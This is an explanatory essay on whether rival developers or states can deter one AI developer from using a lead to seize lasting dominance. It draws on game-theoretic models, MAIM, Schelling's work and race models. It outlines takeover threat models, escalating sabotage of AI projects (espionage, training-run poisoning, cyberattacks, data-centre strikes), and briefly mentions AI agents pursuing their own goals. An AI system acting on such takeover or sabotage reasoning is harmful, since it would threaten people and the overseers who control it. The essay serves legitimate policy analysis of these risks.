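# When a coalition can deter an AI developer from seizing a decisive lead, and when it cannot

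## What it means to deter a first mover

Coalition deterrence means keeping one party from seizing power over the others by making it expect several of them to respond together. States have relied on it for centuries. People have recently begun to discuss it for artificial intelligence, because a handful of developers lead the field and some observers fear that one of them could turn its lead into lasting control over the rest. Most of this discussion concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that at least matches the most competent humans in every kind of cognitive work, but a narrower system with enough military or economic power would raise the same problem.

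Suppose five developers, A to E, have similar numbers of chips, equally good researchers and similarly strong models. For some time they have all held to a moderate pace, and each has a fair idea of what the others are building. Then A's staff find a way to make AI systems do most of the work of improving their successors. A could share the news, or it could keep quiet, move most of its computers onto the new method and hope that within a few months nothing the others do will matter. If the other four find out in time, they can cut A off from suppliers, break into its systems or pool their own research, and together they have about four times A's resources. So A has to guess whether they would find out and whether they would act.

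Much of the temptation to race comes from secrecy. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can each race or hold back. When a firm's newest capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them, a longer delay before deployment lets it build a bigger lead before its rival can respond, which makes restraint harder to sustain.

If A goes ahead, it is the first mover, the developer that first tries to turn an AI lead into lasting dominance over the others. Its dash is also a defection, a breach of restraint for the sake of getting ahead, whether the five had signed an agreement or were simply all holding back. Some authors use "defection" more loosely. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) presents the case for racing, which it rejects, as a table in which a developer "defects" simply by racing. Two developers that hold back get 3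 units each and two that race get 2 each, while a lone racer gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Racing gives a developer more whatever the other does (4 against 3, or 2 against 0), so both race and both end up worse off than if they had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. However, the table doesn't let either developer respond to the other's defection, and deterrence depends on that response.

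A wants a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all its rivals and to keep doing so. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote, defined it as an advantage sufficient for complete world domination. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, add that no other actor can effectively challenge the winner. The lead therefore has to hold against the rivals combined. A might be well ahead of each of B and C and still fall short, because rivals who have only lost a race can resist jointly and may eventually catch up.

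### Companies, states and AI agents

The options for deterring A depend on what kind of actor it is. If the five are companies in one country, their government can inspect A, enforce a contract among the five or take over A's project. It can also forbid the other four to act together against A, for instance under competition law. The other four have only modest means of their own. B, for example, may refuse to sell A computing time, but it may not lawfully wreck A's data centre. A company that won a decisive strategic advantage would also have one over its own government, so the government has its own reason to intervene.

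States have no higher authority to enforce their promises, and they have rougher tools. Barnett and Scher describe escalating options, from cyberattacks and model poisoning to destroying data centres and chip supply chains. Under the proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) regime, states would sabotage any rival's project that aims at dominance. A company can also become part of a state's effort partway through if its government nationalises the work.

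An AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision, may act for a company or a state, watching rivals and perhaps deciding when to retaliate. Deterrence then depends on the gains and losses of whoever it serves. If an agent instead pursues its own goals, it is much less clear what would count as a loss. Being shut down or losing access to computers might, but fines and trade sanctions might not matter to it. Agents may also be able to make binding commitments in a way people can't, because others can in principle read their code.

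### When the first mover goes ahead

A's choice comes down to a comparison. Let q be the chance that the dash succeeds, V the prize if it does, L the loss A suffers if the others stop it, and S the value to A of leaving things as they are. A defects when

qV − (1 − q)L > S.

Suppose V = 100, L = 50 and S = 20. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real values. At q = 0.4 the dash is worth 40 − 30 = 10, less than the 20 that A already has, so A stays put. At q = 0.5 it is worth 50 − 25 = 25, so A dashes. Deterrence fails when q exceeds (S + L)/(V + L), which here is 70/150, or about 0.47. With these numbers, A could therefore dash even if it thought failure slightly more likely than success.

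*Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment* (Nakao, 2019) uses nearly the same inequality for a war between two states and shows how two kinds of threat can deter. Denial makes the bid more likely to fail, for example by disabling the project, and so lowers q. Punishment harms the defector whether or not anyone stops the bid. If the others can make A lose 20 in either case, say by shutting it out of their markets during the dash, the threshold rises from 0.47 to 0.6.

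A developer that gains a decisive strategic advantage can refuse punishment, because it can order B, C, D and E to lift their sanctions. A penalty that would arrive after the dash therefore adds to A's loss, L, only if the bid fails. Such penalties deter A less as success becomes more likely, and have almost no deterrent effect when A is nearly sure of winning. To hold back a developer with a 0.8 chance of success, the others would have to raise L from 50 to 300.

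Denial is weak in a different way, because small amounts of it achieve very little. Nakao finds that a defender much weaker than the aggressor does best by relying only on punishment, because its forces would hardly change the odds of a fight, while a defender of comparable strength does best with denial alone. The model has only two parties, and Nakao warns against applying it to more. Still, it suggests that four developers together can make a different kind of threat from the kind B can make alone.

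### When the others respond

So far q has been a given. Much of it is in the hands of B, C, D and E, and each of them has its own sum to do. A coalition member acts when

(benefit of stopping the bid) × (chance that its own action makes the difference) > cost of acting.

Suppose B also values the status quo at 20 and would lose all of it under A's rule. If B's action cuts A's chance of success by 0.2, acting is worth 0.2 × 20 = 4 to B, so B will act if that means giving up 3 but not if it means giving up 5. Suppose the same is true of C, D and E, and that A's chance of success is 0.9 if nobody acts and falls by 0.2 with each rival that does.

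| Rivals that act | A's chance of success (q) | Value of the dash to A | A's choice, with the status quo worth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 85 | defects |
| 1 | 0.7 | 55 | defects |
| 2 | 0.5 | 25 | defects |
| 3 | 0.3 | −5 | holds back |
| 4 | 0.1 | −35 | holds back |

If acting costs each rival 3, all four are ready to act, and A foresees this and doesn't make the dash. If acting costs 5, none of them will act, and A goes ahead with a 0.9 chance of success. A's V, L and S are the same in both cases, but q is high in the second because A expects the others to stay out. Even at a cost of 5, each of the four would have been better off if they had all acted, since each would have gained 16. This is the free-rider problem. Equal steps of 0.2 are also a generous assumption. If small amounts of denial barely affect the outcome, as in Nakao's model, a rival that expects to act alone has even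 less reason to start.

*Third-party interest, resource value, and the likelihood of conflict* (Battiston, Bizzarri and Franceschin, 2025) derives the same dependence formally for a simpler case. An aggressor wants a resource such as an oil field, and one powerful outsider with an interest in the field can defend its owner. The aggressor wins with some probability if the outsider stays out, and loses for certain if it intervenes. The outsider therefore intervenes when that probability times the value of the resource exceeds its cost of intervening. The aggressor attacks only when the same product is larger than its own cost and smaller than the outsider's. With an even chance of winning, a cost of 10 to the aggressor and a cost of 30 to the outsider, attacks occur only over resources worth between 20 and 60, because less valuable resources are not worth the cost of attacking and the outsider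 would defend more valuable ones.

A bigger prize does not always make defection more likely. If A's dominance would be ruinous for the losers, they also have more at stake, so the benefit in their condition grows along with V in A's. But the outsider in the model decides the outcome alone, which none of A's four rivals can do.

Timing is also a problem, because B makes its threat before A moves but has to carry it out afterwards, when the threat has already failed and only the expense remains. The Monkey Cage's *Thomas Schelling has died* (2016) explains that a farsighted opponent works out that punishment will no longer be worth its cost, and ignores the threat. Schelling, an economist whose work shaped Cold War thinking about deterrence, proposed that the threatener bind itself. A credible commitment is a promise or threat that others believe its maker will carry out, typically because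 the maker has arranged to suffer if it does not. Suppose B has put up a deposit of 2 that it forfeits by standing aside. Acting is now worth 4 + 2 = 6 to B, against a cost of 5, so B acts.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for Schelling's Nobel prize, *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), adds that such a commitment works only if undoing it is impossible or would badly hurt whoever made it. The commitment need not make retaliation certain. If A's four rivals respond either together or not at all, a joint response with a probability of about 0.54 is enough to lower A's overall chance of success to 0.47. A threat that leaves something to chance is also easier to believe, since the party making it expects to lose less. The balance lasts only while retaliation stays probable and harsh enough relative to the gain, and a change in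 technology can upset it even if nobody's aims change.

The arithmetic also depends on conditions that Barnett and Scher point out: A has to know which activities would provoke a response, its rivals have to be able to detect those activities, and A has to weigh costs and benefits as its rivals expect.

### Where the disagreements lie

Much of the dispute over whether anyone can deter a first mover is about the size of these quantities. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Mitre (2025) of RAND warned that AGI might suddenly produce a decisive "wonder weapon", which would make the prize, V, very large and probably q as well. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) asks what separates a temporary economic lead from a lasting one. It describes one view in which rivals invest and imitate until the early advantage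 erodes, and another in which the leader entrenches itself permanently. If V were 20 instead of 100, A would have no reason to defect at any odds.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that the expectation of an overwhelming and enduring advantage would itself drive an all-out race. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to prepare counters to an adversary's AI-enabled forces. In terms of A's condition, these measures would reduce what a first mover could hope to win without requiring anybody to stop its project.

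S is open to dispute because it depends on what A thinks the others are doing. Holding back is worth 20 only if the others hold back too. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with the United States and China in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation would bring the most growth but mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome. A state that already lives with sabotage has less to lose by dashing for the lead, and if S falls to 0, the threshold drops to 0.33. Advocates of verified restraint try to raise S. An agreement with inspections and shared benefits that raised it to 50 would put the threshold at 0.67.

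L is more complicated, because some of what A risks does not come from its rivals. A hurried project might lose control of its AI and bring disaster on everyone, A included. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that this prospect does not deter, because a catastrophe that strikes all players alike enters every player's payoff in the same way and cancels out of the choice, so waiting protects nobody. The argument depends on the danger being the same whatever A does, as it would be if somebody else were going to dash anyway. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, the risk grows with how far the leading firm has outrun safety research, so a leader can reduce it by pausing, and a firm that pauses can rely to some extent on its rival's own wish to avoid disaster. When the risk is high enough, an all-out race is no longer an equilibrium, meaning that at least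 one firm would gain by departing from it alone. Whether a shared danger restrains A thus depends on what A expects the others to do if it holds back.

The biggest disagreement is over q. Those who expect rivals to block any bid think a dash on this scale would be visible and easy to disrupt. Those who expect threats to fail think that A could finish before anyone noticed, or that the others would notice but leave it to someone else to respond. Better monitoring would make a hidden dash easier to detect, but it would not reduce what B loses by responding.

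## The view that rivals will block any bid for dominance

The case for deterrence starts from balance-of-power theory. No government stands above states, so each has to look after its own survival, and a state strong enough to dominate the others endangers them all, whatever it intends. The theory predicts that the others will resist it. In the version that the political scientist Kenneth Waltz published in 1979, they can do this without a treaty, without trusting one another, and without even wanting a balance, because a balance results from each state trying to survive.

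States can balance by building up their own strength or by forming alliances. Waltz expected a state with a free choice to join the weaker of two coalitions. If it joins the stronger one, which theorists call bandwagoning, it helps that side win and is then at its mercy. Fear of a common threat can outweigh strong dislike. In 1894, for example, republican France allied with tsarist Russia against Germany. If the five developers in the earlier example are states, the theory implies that B and C would work together against A's bid for dominance once they discovered it, even if they had been bitter rivals until then.

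Waltz conceded that the theory's predictions are indeterminate, since it describes a tendency towards balance but doesn't specify when a balance exists. Stephen Walt, who revised the theory in 1985, argued that states balance against whoever seems most threatening, and that very weak states are more likely to side with the threat. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, Waltz also grants that a theory stops applying when the conditions it assumed have changed. AI might change one such condition, the time available to respond. Armies and alliances can take years to build, whereas A hopes to finish within months.

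### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

MAIM is meant to work at that speed because A's rivals only have to disable its project, not match its strength. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed the idea. Superintelligence means AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The paper argues that a state about to build it alone endangers its rivals whether or not it can control the system. It could dominate them if it keeps control, and would expose everyone to the system if it loses control. The danger of losing control may do little to restrain A, but it gives the others a further reason to stop A.

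*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) adds the military argument. Hendrycks and Khoja worry more about the pace of invention than about any particular weapon. A state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could develop and field new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might even find a way around its rivals' nuclear deterrents. American assurances of peaceful use would not reassure Russia. Even A's allies would have reason to worry, since an AI that escaped A's control would threaten them too.

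The rivals respond in escalating steps. They begin with espionage to learn how far A has got. They then turn to covert sabotage, using insiders or hackers to spoil a training run so that the finished model performs worse than expected. Open cyberattacks follow, for instance on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and then physical attacks on the data centres themselves. Beyond those, rivals could threaten things A values that have nothing to do with AI. Hendrycks and colleagues treat physical attack as a last resort. The earlier steps require fewer resources and give A repeated chances to stop.

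This argument assumes that the project is easy to damage. Frontier AI needs hardware worth billions of dollars, in data centres so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. In September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja judged security at most AI labs remarkably lax, and thought that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A could try to fix these weaknesses, but that would take time and money it needs for its bid for dominance, so its rivals gain something even from sabotage that A learns to withstand.

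The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each side could answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one of its own. But MAIM relies mainly on denial, and its threat is easier to believe than a threat of retaliation. Retaliation comes too late to prevent the harm, which is the problem Schelling's binding commitments were meant to solve. A's rivals have a reason to sabotage an unfinished project even if they never promised to, because doing so still prevents the harm. The prospect of sabotage can deter A even if A does not know who would attack, and a saboteur that stays hidden is also harder to punish.

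Hendrycks and colleagues expect this standoff to arise by default, but think states will have to work to make it safe. They want states to make the escalation ladder common knowledge, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war, and to keep dangerous capabilities in the hands of rational actors. They also want states to distinguish threatening projects from ordinary uses of AI, and to move from spying towards agreed inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja add that states should avoid hardening their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation.

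The last measure conflicts with another aim of the same strategy, keeping advanced AI away from terrorists, which calls for better security. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* suggests that anyone who prefers MAIM to a race should not pursue the highest level of cybersecurity, because rivals would then see less and their cyberattacks would be less effective. But a laboratory that foreign intelligence services can get into may also be open to criminals, and states would have to find a way to keep criminals out without also shutting out the intelligence services.

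### Whether one rival is enough

According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a state can expect to lose its project if any rival believes the project poses an unacceptable risk. This is a much stronger claim than the prediction that states tend to balance, and it implies that deterrence grows with the number of capable rivals.

Suppose that A's dash would succeed with probability 0.9 if nobody interfered, and that each rival independently has a 0.3 chance of disabling it. With one rival, A's chance of success is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, well above the 0.47 at which A finds the dash worthwhile. With two rivals it is 0.44, so A holds back, and with four it is 0.22. A single successful attack is enough to stop the dash here, whereas in the earlier example three rivals had to act together because each reduced A's chances by only 0.2.

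These rivals need not be good at AI, so counting only the leading developers understates the number of possible saboteurs. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a short public version of the argument, expects Vladimir Putin to threaten sabotage even though Russia has little chance of building superintelligence first. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to attack, because Russia cannot otherwise compete. A state without a frontier project also has none to lose if A strikes back.

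Four rivals may be no more likely than one to disable A's project. Their attacks may not be independent. If all four rely on the same flaw in A's software and A repairs it, they all fail. The rivals may also wait for one another to act. If that makes each of them only a quarter as likely to disable the project as a lone rival would be, their combined chance is about 0.27, slightly below the lone rival's 0.3.

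Finally, more rivals means more false alarms. If each rival has a 5 percent chance of mistaking a harmless project for a bid for dominance and attacking it, the chance that at least one of four rivals does so is 19 percent. This weakens deterrence, because a state that expects sabotage even if it holds back has less to lose by trying for dominance.

### Replies to the critics

Iskander Rehman of RAND and his colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this description better fits the bid for superintelligence, and that sabotaging the bid is self-defense. They expect norms to change accordingly, much as mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930 but later became official thinking.

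The reply may justify the threat, but the threat could still be coercive, since a state can coerce another in self-defence. Deterrence depends on whether A sees the threat as defensive. A government that believes it is only keeping up with a rival will regard an attack on its data centres as aggression and may retaliate, whereas a government that knew it was in the wrong would stop.

Rehman and colleagues also doubt that MAIM can deter A, because A loses its programme whether it stops voluntarily or its rivals sabotage it. The inequality from the earlier example supports their argument. Suppose failure merely returns A to the status quo, worth 20. A then gets 100 if the dash succeeds and 20 if it fails, so it should try however poor the odds. David Abecassis, another critic, similarly argues that sabotage would not hurt a dedicated rival enough to deter it.

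Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would be useful even against a state that refuses to be deterred. A would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research, and might choose less risky methods if its rivals reserved their worst threats for the riskiest ones. If A hardened its project and refused to negotiate, its rivals would know its intentions and could justify stronger steps. Hendrycks and Khoja believe no state that foresaw this response would press on regardless. Their point about protection and research shows how MAIM could slow A without deterring it. Their claim that no state would press on depends on the upper rungs of the ladder, where A stands to lose more than the project.

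Other critics fear that poor intelligence or a sudden breakthrough would lead to a premature attack. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the danger but attribute it to the race, arguing that frightened states would attack one another's projects with or without a doctrine. They see MAIM as a way to give order to attacks that would happen anyway. Their argument is persuasive only if that prediction is right. If most governments would otherwise do nothing beyond spying, preparing to sabotage adds a new danger. In support of the prediction, Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence services and cyber commands already routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare cyberattacks against it. That makes espionage and preparation likely, but it doesn't show that states would launch missile strikes, which are not routine.

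They also have to say what would trigger a response, and they name an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy rather than helping human researchers. Delaney and Wildeford (in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*) doubted that one country could pull decisively ahead, since the United States and China seemed only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a gap of months into an overwhelming one.

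Abecassis drew the opposite conclusion from the same process, because a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections of months to years. Their position therefore holds only if the recursion is fast enough to frighten A's rivals but slow enough to let them act. If it proved too fast, Hendrycks and Khoja would move the trigger earlier and rely on inspections to enforce it.

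Proponents of this view deny that the trigger for acting against a developer must be precise. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. This is weak evidence, because rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone. A blackout is also easier to recognise than the point at which AI systems have taken over a laboratory's research. A developer could hand over the work one task at a time, leaving its rivals no obvious moment to strike.

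### A slower race and a wider coalition

Sabotage may be unable to permanently prevent a bid for dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it would slow AI development and prevent a race while it lasted. Attacks on large data centres can't stop people from finding better algorithms or designing better chips, and training may eventually not need large data centres. The delay could still be valuable, since it would give researchers time to work on keeping AI under control and governments time to agree on safeguards.

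Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mainly warn that cyberattacks and covert sabotage might stop working. A state-backed project might use large numbers of AI systems to find and fix its own software flaws, while tighter physical security kept saboteurs out. Rivals could then threaten only missile strikes, and one of them might fire on a data centre in the mistaken belief that it held the most advanced project, risking a nuclear war. The pair also point out that MAIM works only among states that already believe in it, because a government that doesn't expect sabotage won't be deterred by it. An uncontrolled race could also lead to nuclear escalation, and they leave open which danger is greater and whether states should pursue deterrence at all.

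The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a proposal from 2026, would let European states and others take part in the threat. An international organisation would gather most of the world's frontier computing power in a few secure facilities and cut off members that broke the rules. Members would also hold their own remote off-switches, which a minority of perhaps 30 percent could trigger. This threshold is low enough that allies could not easily shield an offender and high enough that one or two states could not misuse the switches. Individual states with the means could still fall back on missile strikes.

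Such a switch would fix two problems with a system where any single rival may attack. Using it is far less drastic than a missile strike, and one mistaken government can't use it alone. However, A would have to accept the switches before making its bid for dominance.

Until then the strategy relies on warnings. France and the United Kingdom, both nuclear powers, would announce deliberately vague thresholds to allies as well as adversaries, and describe escalating responses, from market restrictions to cyberattacks to missile strikes. The proposal draws on *Coercive Cooperation*, an essay on using strategic pressure to overcome barriers to mutual benefit instead of forcing concessions. Its author expects that even the United States would need more than three to five years after reaching AGI to gain a decisive military advantage, which would leave time to respond. But the author guesses that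 France is unlikely to act before AI has automated a substantial part of AI research, and is unsure whether the approach would do more good than harm.

European governments might prefer not to threaten their most powerful ally. In a post on the forum LessWrong about how middle powers could prevent superintelligence, eva b describes an alternative called the "Vassal's Wager": a middle power sides with a superpower and hopes that the winner will respect its sovereignty. Each state that bandwagons in this way weakens the coalition.

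### What the view requires

Delaney takes an American project and a Chinese saboteur as his example and reduces the argument to three premises: China expects to lose nearly all its power, it attacks, and the United States backs down. He gives them odds of about 70, 60 and 60 percent, each assuming that the earlier ones hold, which multiply to roughly 25 percent. That is his estimate of the chance that threats or sabotage will slow AI by at least six months, a more modest result than preventing every bid. For rivals to block any bid, all of the following must be true:

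- A's rivals believe that its success would leave them powerless. Delaney notes that many influential people in China doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, and that even a superintelligence might struggle to neutralise every nuclear weapon.
- They recognise the bid in time, which AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* calls into question.
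- At least one of them can disable the project, and A can't protect it fast enough. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. MAIM's supporters count on cyberattacks and fragile supply chains to make that unnecessary.
- At least one rival that can act is willing to risk retaliation and doesn't leave the job to somebody else.
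- A believes the threat, has more to lose from a failed bid than from stopping, and would sooner back down than escalate.
- A state that holds back is reasonably safe from sabotage, so that restraint gains it something.

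## The view that threats fail and the first mover wins

Fear that A will become dominant is supposed to make its rivals resist, but it can also make them speed up their own development. If B doubts that the others would stop A, B's safest course may be to finish first. A can anticipate this, which gives it a reason to start sooner. People who think deterrence will fail expect this kind of rush, in which developers that might have formed a coalition against a first mover each try to move first.

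### Reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Schelling analysed the problem for nuclear powers in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958). He imagined an armed householder who meets an armed burglar downstairs. It may be that neither wants to shoot, but each may do so because he thinks the other is about to. Each also knows the other is thinking this, so a small suspicion might seem certain to grow with every round of reasoning.

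In the version of the argument in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960, reissued in 1980), Schelling shows that suspicion doesn't grow in this way between players who calculate. Suppose each side values peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, being surprised at −0.5, and a simultaneous attack at 0, so both prefer peace even to a successful attack. But there is a known chance, P, that the other side will attack anyway, through error, irrationality or a hidden preference for war. Waiting is then worth (1 − P) − 0.5P and attacking is worth 0.5(1 − P), so a side should attack if P is above 0.5. At P = 0.2, waiting is worth 0.7 and attacking 0.4. At P = 0.8, waiting is worth −0.2 and attacking 0.1.

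Either both sides attack on purpose or neither does. If P is below the limit for both sides, neither does, and the only danger left is the original risk that one attacks anyway. If one side is too unreliable, the other attacks in self-defence, and the unreliable side foresees this and attacks too. Schelling gets a gradual spiral only by assuming that people shoot from nervousness, which rises as the other person looks more nervous.

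More generally, if a surprise attack is worth h, peace holds only while P is below 1 − h. A larger first-strike advantage (the gain from acting before a rival rather than after) means that less suspicion is enough to start a war. At h = 0.95, a 5 percent chance of attack is enough. If h is above 1, both sides attack even without suspicion. Those who expect a rush for AI dominance believe that h is above 1.

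But Schelling also allows for a surprise that may fail. If it succeeds with probability Q, the limit on P becomes 1 − Qh. If dominance is worth five times as much as peace, restraint is impossible when a dash has more than a one in five chance of success. When the chance is one in ten, restraint survives as long as each side thinks the other is less than 50 percent likely to dash.

A long standoff is harder to keep up, because small risks accumulate. In Schelling's model, the two sides take turns, and each turn carries the same chance of an irrational attack. If that chance is 5 percent and the other side has 14 turns left, the chance that it will attack at some point is 51 percent, so the side to move attacks at once. Schelling proposes that each side visibly reduce its own ability to surprise the other, even paying for the other's warning system if necessary. A could, for example, let B's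 inspectors into its data centres. This would lower A's chance of a successful dash, but B would no longer need to dash in self-defence.

### The suicide region

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the finance researcher David Tan argues that an AI race leaves no peaceful option to return to. Two states compete to deploy AGI. The leader pays a cost I. With probability π the AGI is safe and the leader wins a prize V. Otherwise a disaster costs each state D. Tan assumes that the follower's share of the prize is close to zero, which gives these expected payoffs:

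Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

Leading is better than following whenever V is above I/π, because the harm from a disaster falls on both states and cancels out. Leading has a positive expected payoff only when V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the suicide region, because each state deploys there to keep the other from winning, even though its own expected payoff is negative.

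With I = 1, D = 100 and π = 0.5, the region covers prizes worth 2 to 102. If the prize is worth 50, the leader's expected payoff is −26 and the follower's is −50, so both try to lead. Doubling D, the harm from a disaster, only raises the upper limit to 202. Tan infers that even a limited disaster, a "warning shot", would not stop the race, since the winner would still take everything.

Nuclear deterrence differs because waiting is safe. A state that can retaliate after an attack expects to be left alone, so its payoff from not striking is about 0. A first strike is then worthwhile only if V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where π is now the chance that the strike destroys the other side's arsenal.

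| π | Prize needed to deploy AGI first | Prize needed to launch a nuclear first strike |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 910 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 102 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 12 |

Even nuclear deterrence weakens greatly as a first strike becomes more reliable, which is why nuclear powers hide missiles in submarines. The nuclear threshold is also the upper limit of the suicide region. The last two columns differ only because of what a state gets by waiting. Tan gets his result by assuming that if one state waits, the other will deploy.

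If neither deploys, both get 0, which at a prize of 50 is better than the leader's −26. A state should then deploy only if it thinks its rival is more than 52 percent likely to deploy, since 0.52 × 50 = 26. This is Schelling's problem again, with restraint as one possible outcome. Tan acknowledges that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) found restraint to be stable when the cost of misaligned AI exceeds the first mover's advantage. He answers that they modelled the choice before a race begins, whereas he assumes the race is under way and the rival is already accelerating. His conclusion therefore depends on neither state being willing to stop if the other did. If the prize is above 102, though, each state would deploy even if it trusted the other completely, and only a threat or a change in the prize could stop it.

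### Whether a successful leader can be punished

Tan argues that nobody could retaliate against an AI leader, because the leader dominates its rival in every domain if the AGI works, and the disaster has already struck everyone if it fails. In a popular account of the argument, the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, concludes that states would release unfinished and unsafe systems just to stop a rival from deploying first.

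The first reason assumes that dominance comes at once. A follower whose nuclear missiles still worked could threaten the leader after deployment, and it is disputed whether any AI lead would remove that threat. More importantly, the model has no step between the decision to deploy and the result in which rivals could interfere. *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that rivals would disable a threatening project before anyone could use it as a weapon, and if they could do that, they would not need a second strike.

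Suppose we add sabotage to the model, so that rivals stop 90 percent of dashes, whichever state makes them, and a state they stop loses only its investment. At π = 0.5, the prize that makes a dash worthwhile rises from 2 to 20, so a state that could win 50 would still dash. If being stopped also carries a penalty of 50, the threshold rises to 920. Deterrence is therefore possible even in Tan's race, but it requires reliable sabotage and a penalty that the follower does not share.

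Tan's own remedy works the same way. A regulator would make a developer post a deposit in advance and would keep it if the developer deployed an unsafe AGI. At π = 0.5, a penalty of 100 on the leader alone raises the threshold from 2 to 102, the same as in the nuclear case. Tan doubts that this would be enough by itself, because a leader that expected total dominance might consider it worth losing the deposit. In a race between states, there is also no regulator to collect the deposit.

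Another objection is that MAIM has no stable equilibrium. A state facing near-certain nuclear retaliation gains nothing by attacking, but sabotage of an AI project may fail, and if it succeeds, the state may lose only the project. If the payoff from superintelligence is unlimited, any chance of getting it is better than restraint. Each state then also has a reason to sabotage the other before seeing any attempt to build superintelligence.

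This argument proves too much, because an unlimited prize would also make nuclear deterrence impossible. A state would accept any risk of annihilation for a small chance of winning. With a finite prize, restraint can be an equilibrium, though a demanding one. In the first example, A held back if its chance of success was below 0.47. If the prize is worth 1,000 instead of 100, the limit falls to 0.07, and at 10,000 it falls to 0.007. The best reply for MAIM's supporters is still that rivals have their own reasons to sabotage a real bid. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note, mutual deterrence also slows both sides, so a state that holds back does not simply hand over the lead. But if the prize is that large, sabotage has to work almost every time to deter a bid.

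### More competitors and more information

Adding rivals exposes A to more potential saboteurs. It can also make everyone more reckless. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows this with a model in which teams can respond to one another only by racing.

Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The AI then works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. All teams have the same level of enmity towards one another, which is 0 if they don't mind who wins and 1 if a rival's success is as bad to them as a disaster. At an enmity of 1, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

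| μ | Teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 2 | 0% | 1.3% | 10% |
| 10 | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more danger, because each has a smaller chance of winning and so gives up less by taking risks. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins when there are five.

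Information increases the risk because a leader that sees a close competitor cuts its precautions to stay ahead, while a team that knows it is weak takes more risks to catch up. But when enmity and μ are both low, teams can be safer knowing everyone's capabilities than knowing only their own. Reducing enmity always lowers the risk. With five teams, μ = 2 and no information, halving enmity lowers the risk from 60 to 20 percent.

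This seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh's finding that secrecy encourages racing, but the firms in their model can respond when they see a rival's progress. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose a safety level only once, so they cannot reward restraint or punish recklessness. Monitoring therefore helps a coalition that can act on what it learns, but it could make matters worse among developers whose only response is to go faster.

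### Getting ahead in order to be careful

If nobody can stop the race, it matters more who wins it. Some people conclude that a developer they trust should get ahead and then use its lead to work on safety. In *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) calls this "plan C", his condensed version of several scenarios from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He prefers "plan A", a global pause that would ideally last decades, and wants plan C ready in case plan A fails.

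Under plan C, the companies that take the danger of misaligned AI seriously try to get as far ahead of the others as possible. When they are close to superintelligence, they agree to pause for as long as their joint lead allows, perhaps two or six months. They "burn the lead" by using their very advanced AI systems for alignment research, which aims to make AI reliably pursue the goals people intend. They then release what they hope is a safe superintelligence just before a less careful competitor catches up. Alexander calls the plan dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one for a world that can't agree to pause.

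He argues against "SURA" ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness"), the position that careful companies must stop and their employees must quit even if everyone else continues. He thinks this would give up plan C while doing little or nothing to improve the chance of a global pause.

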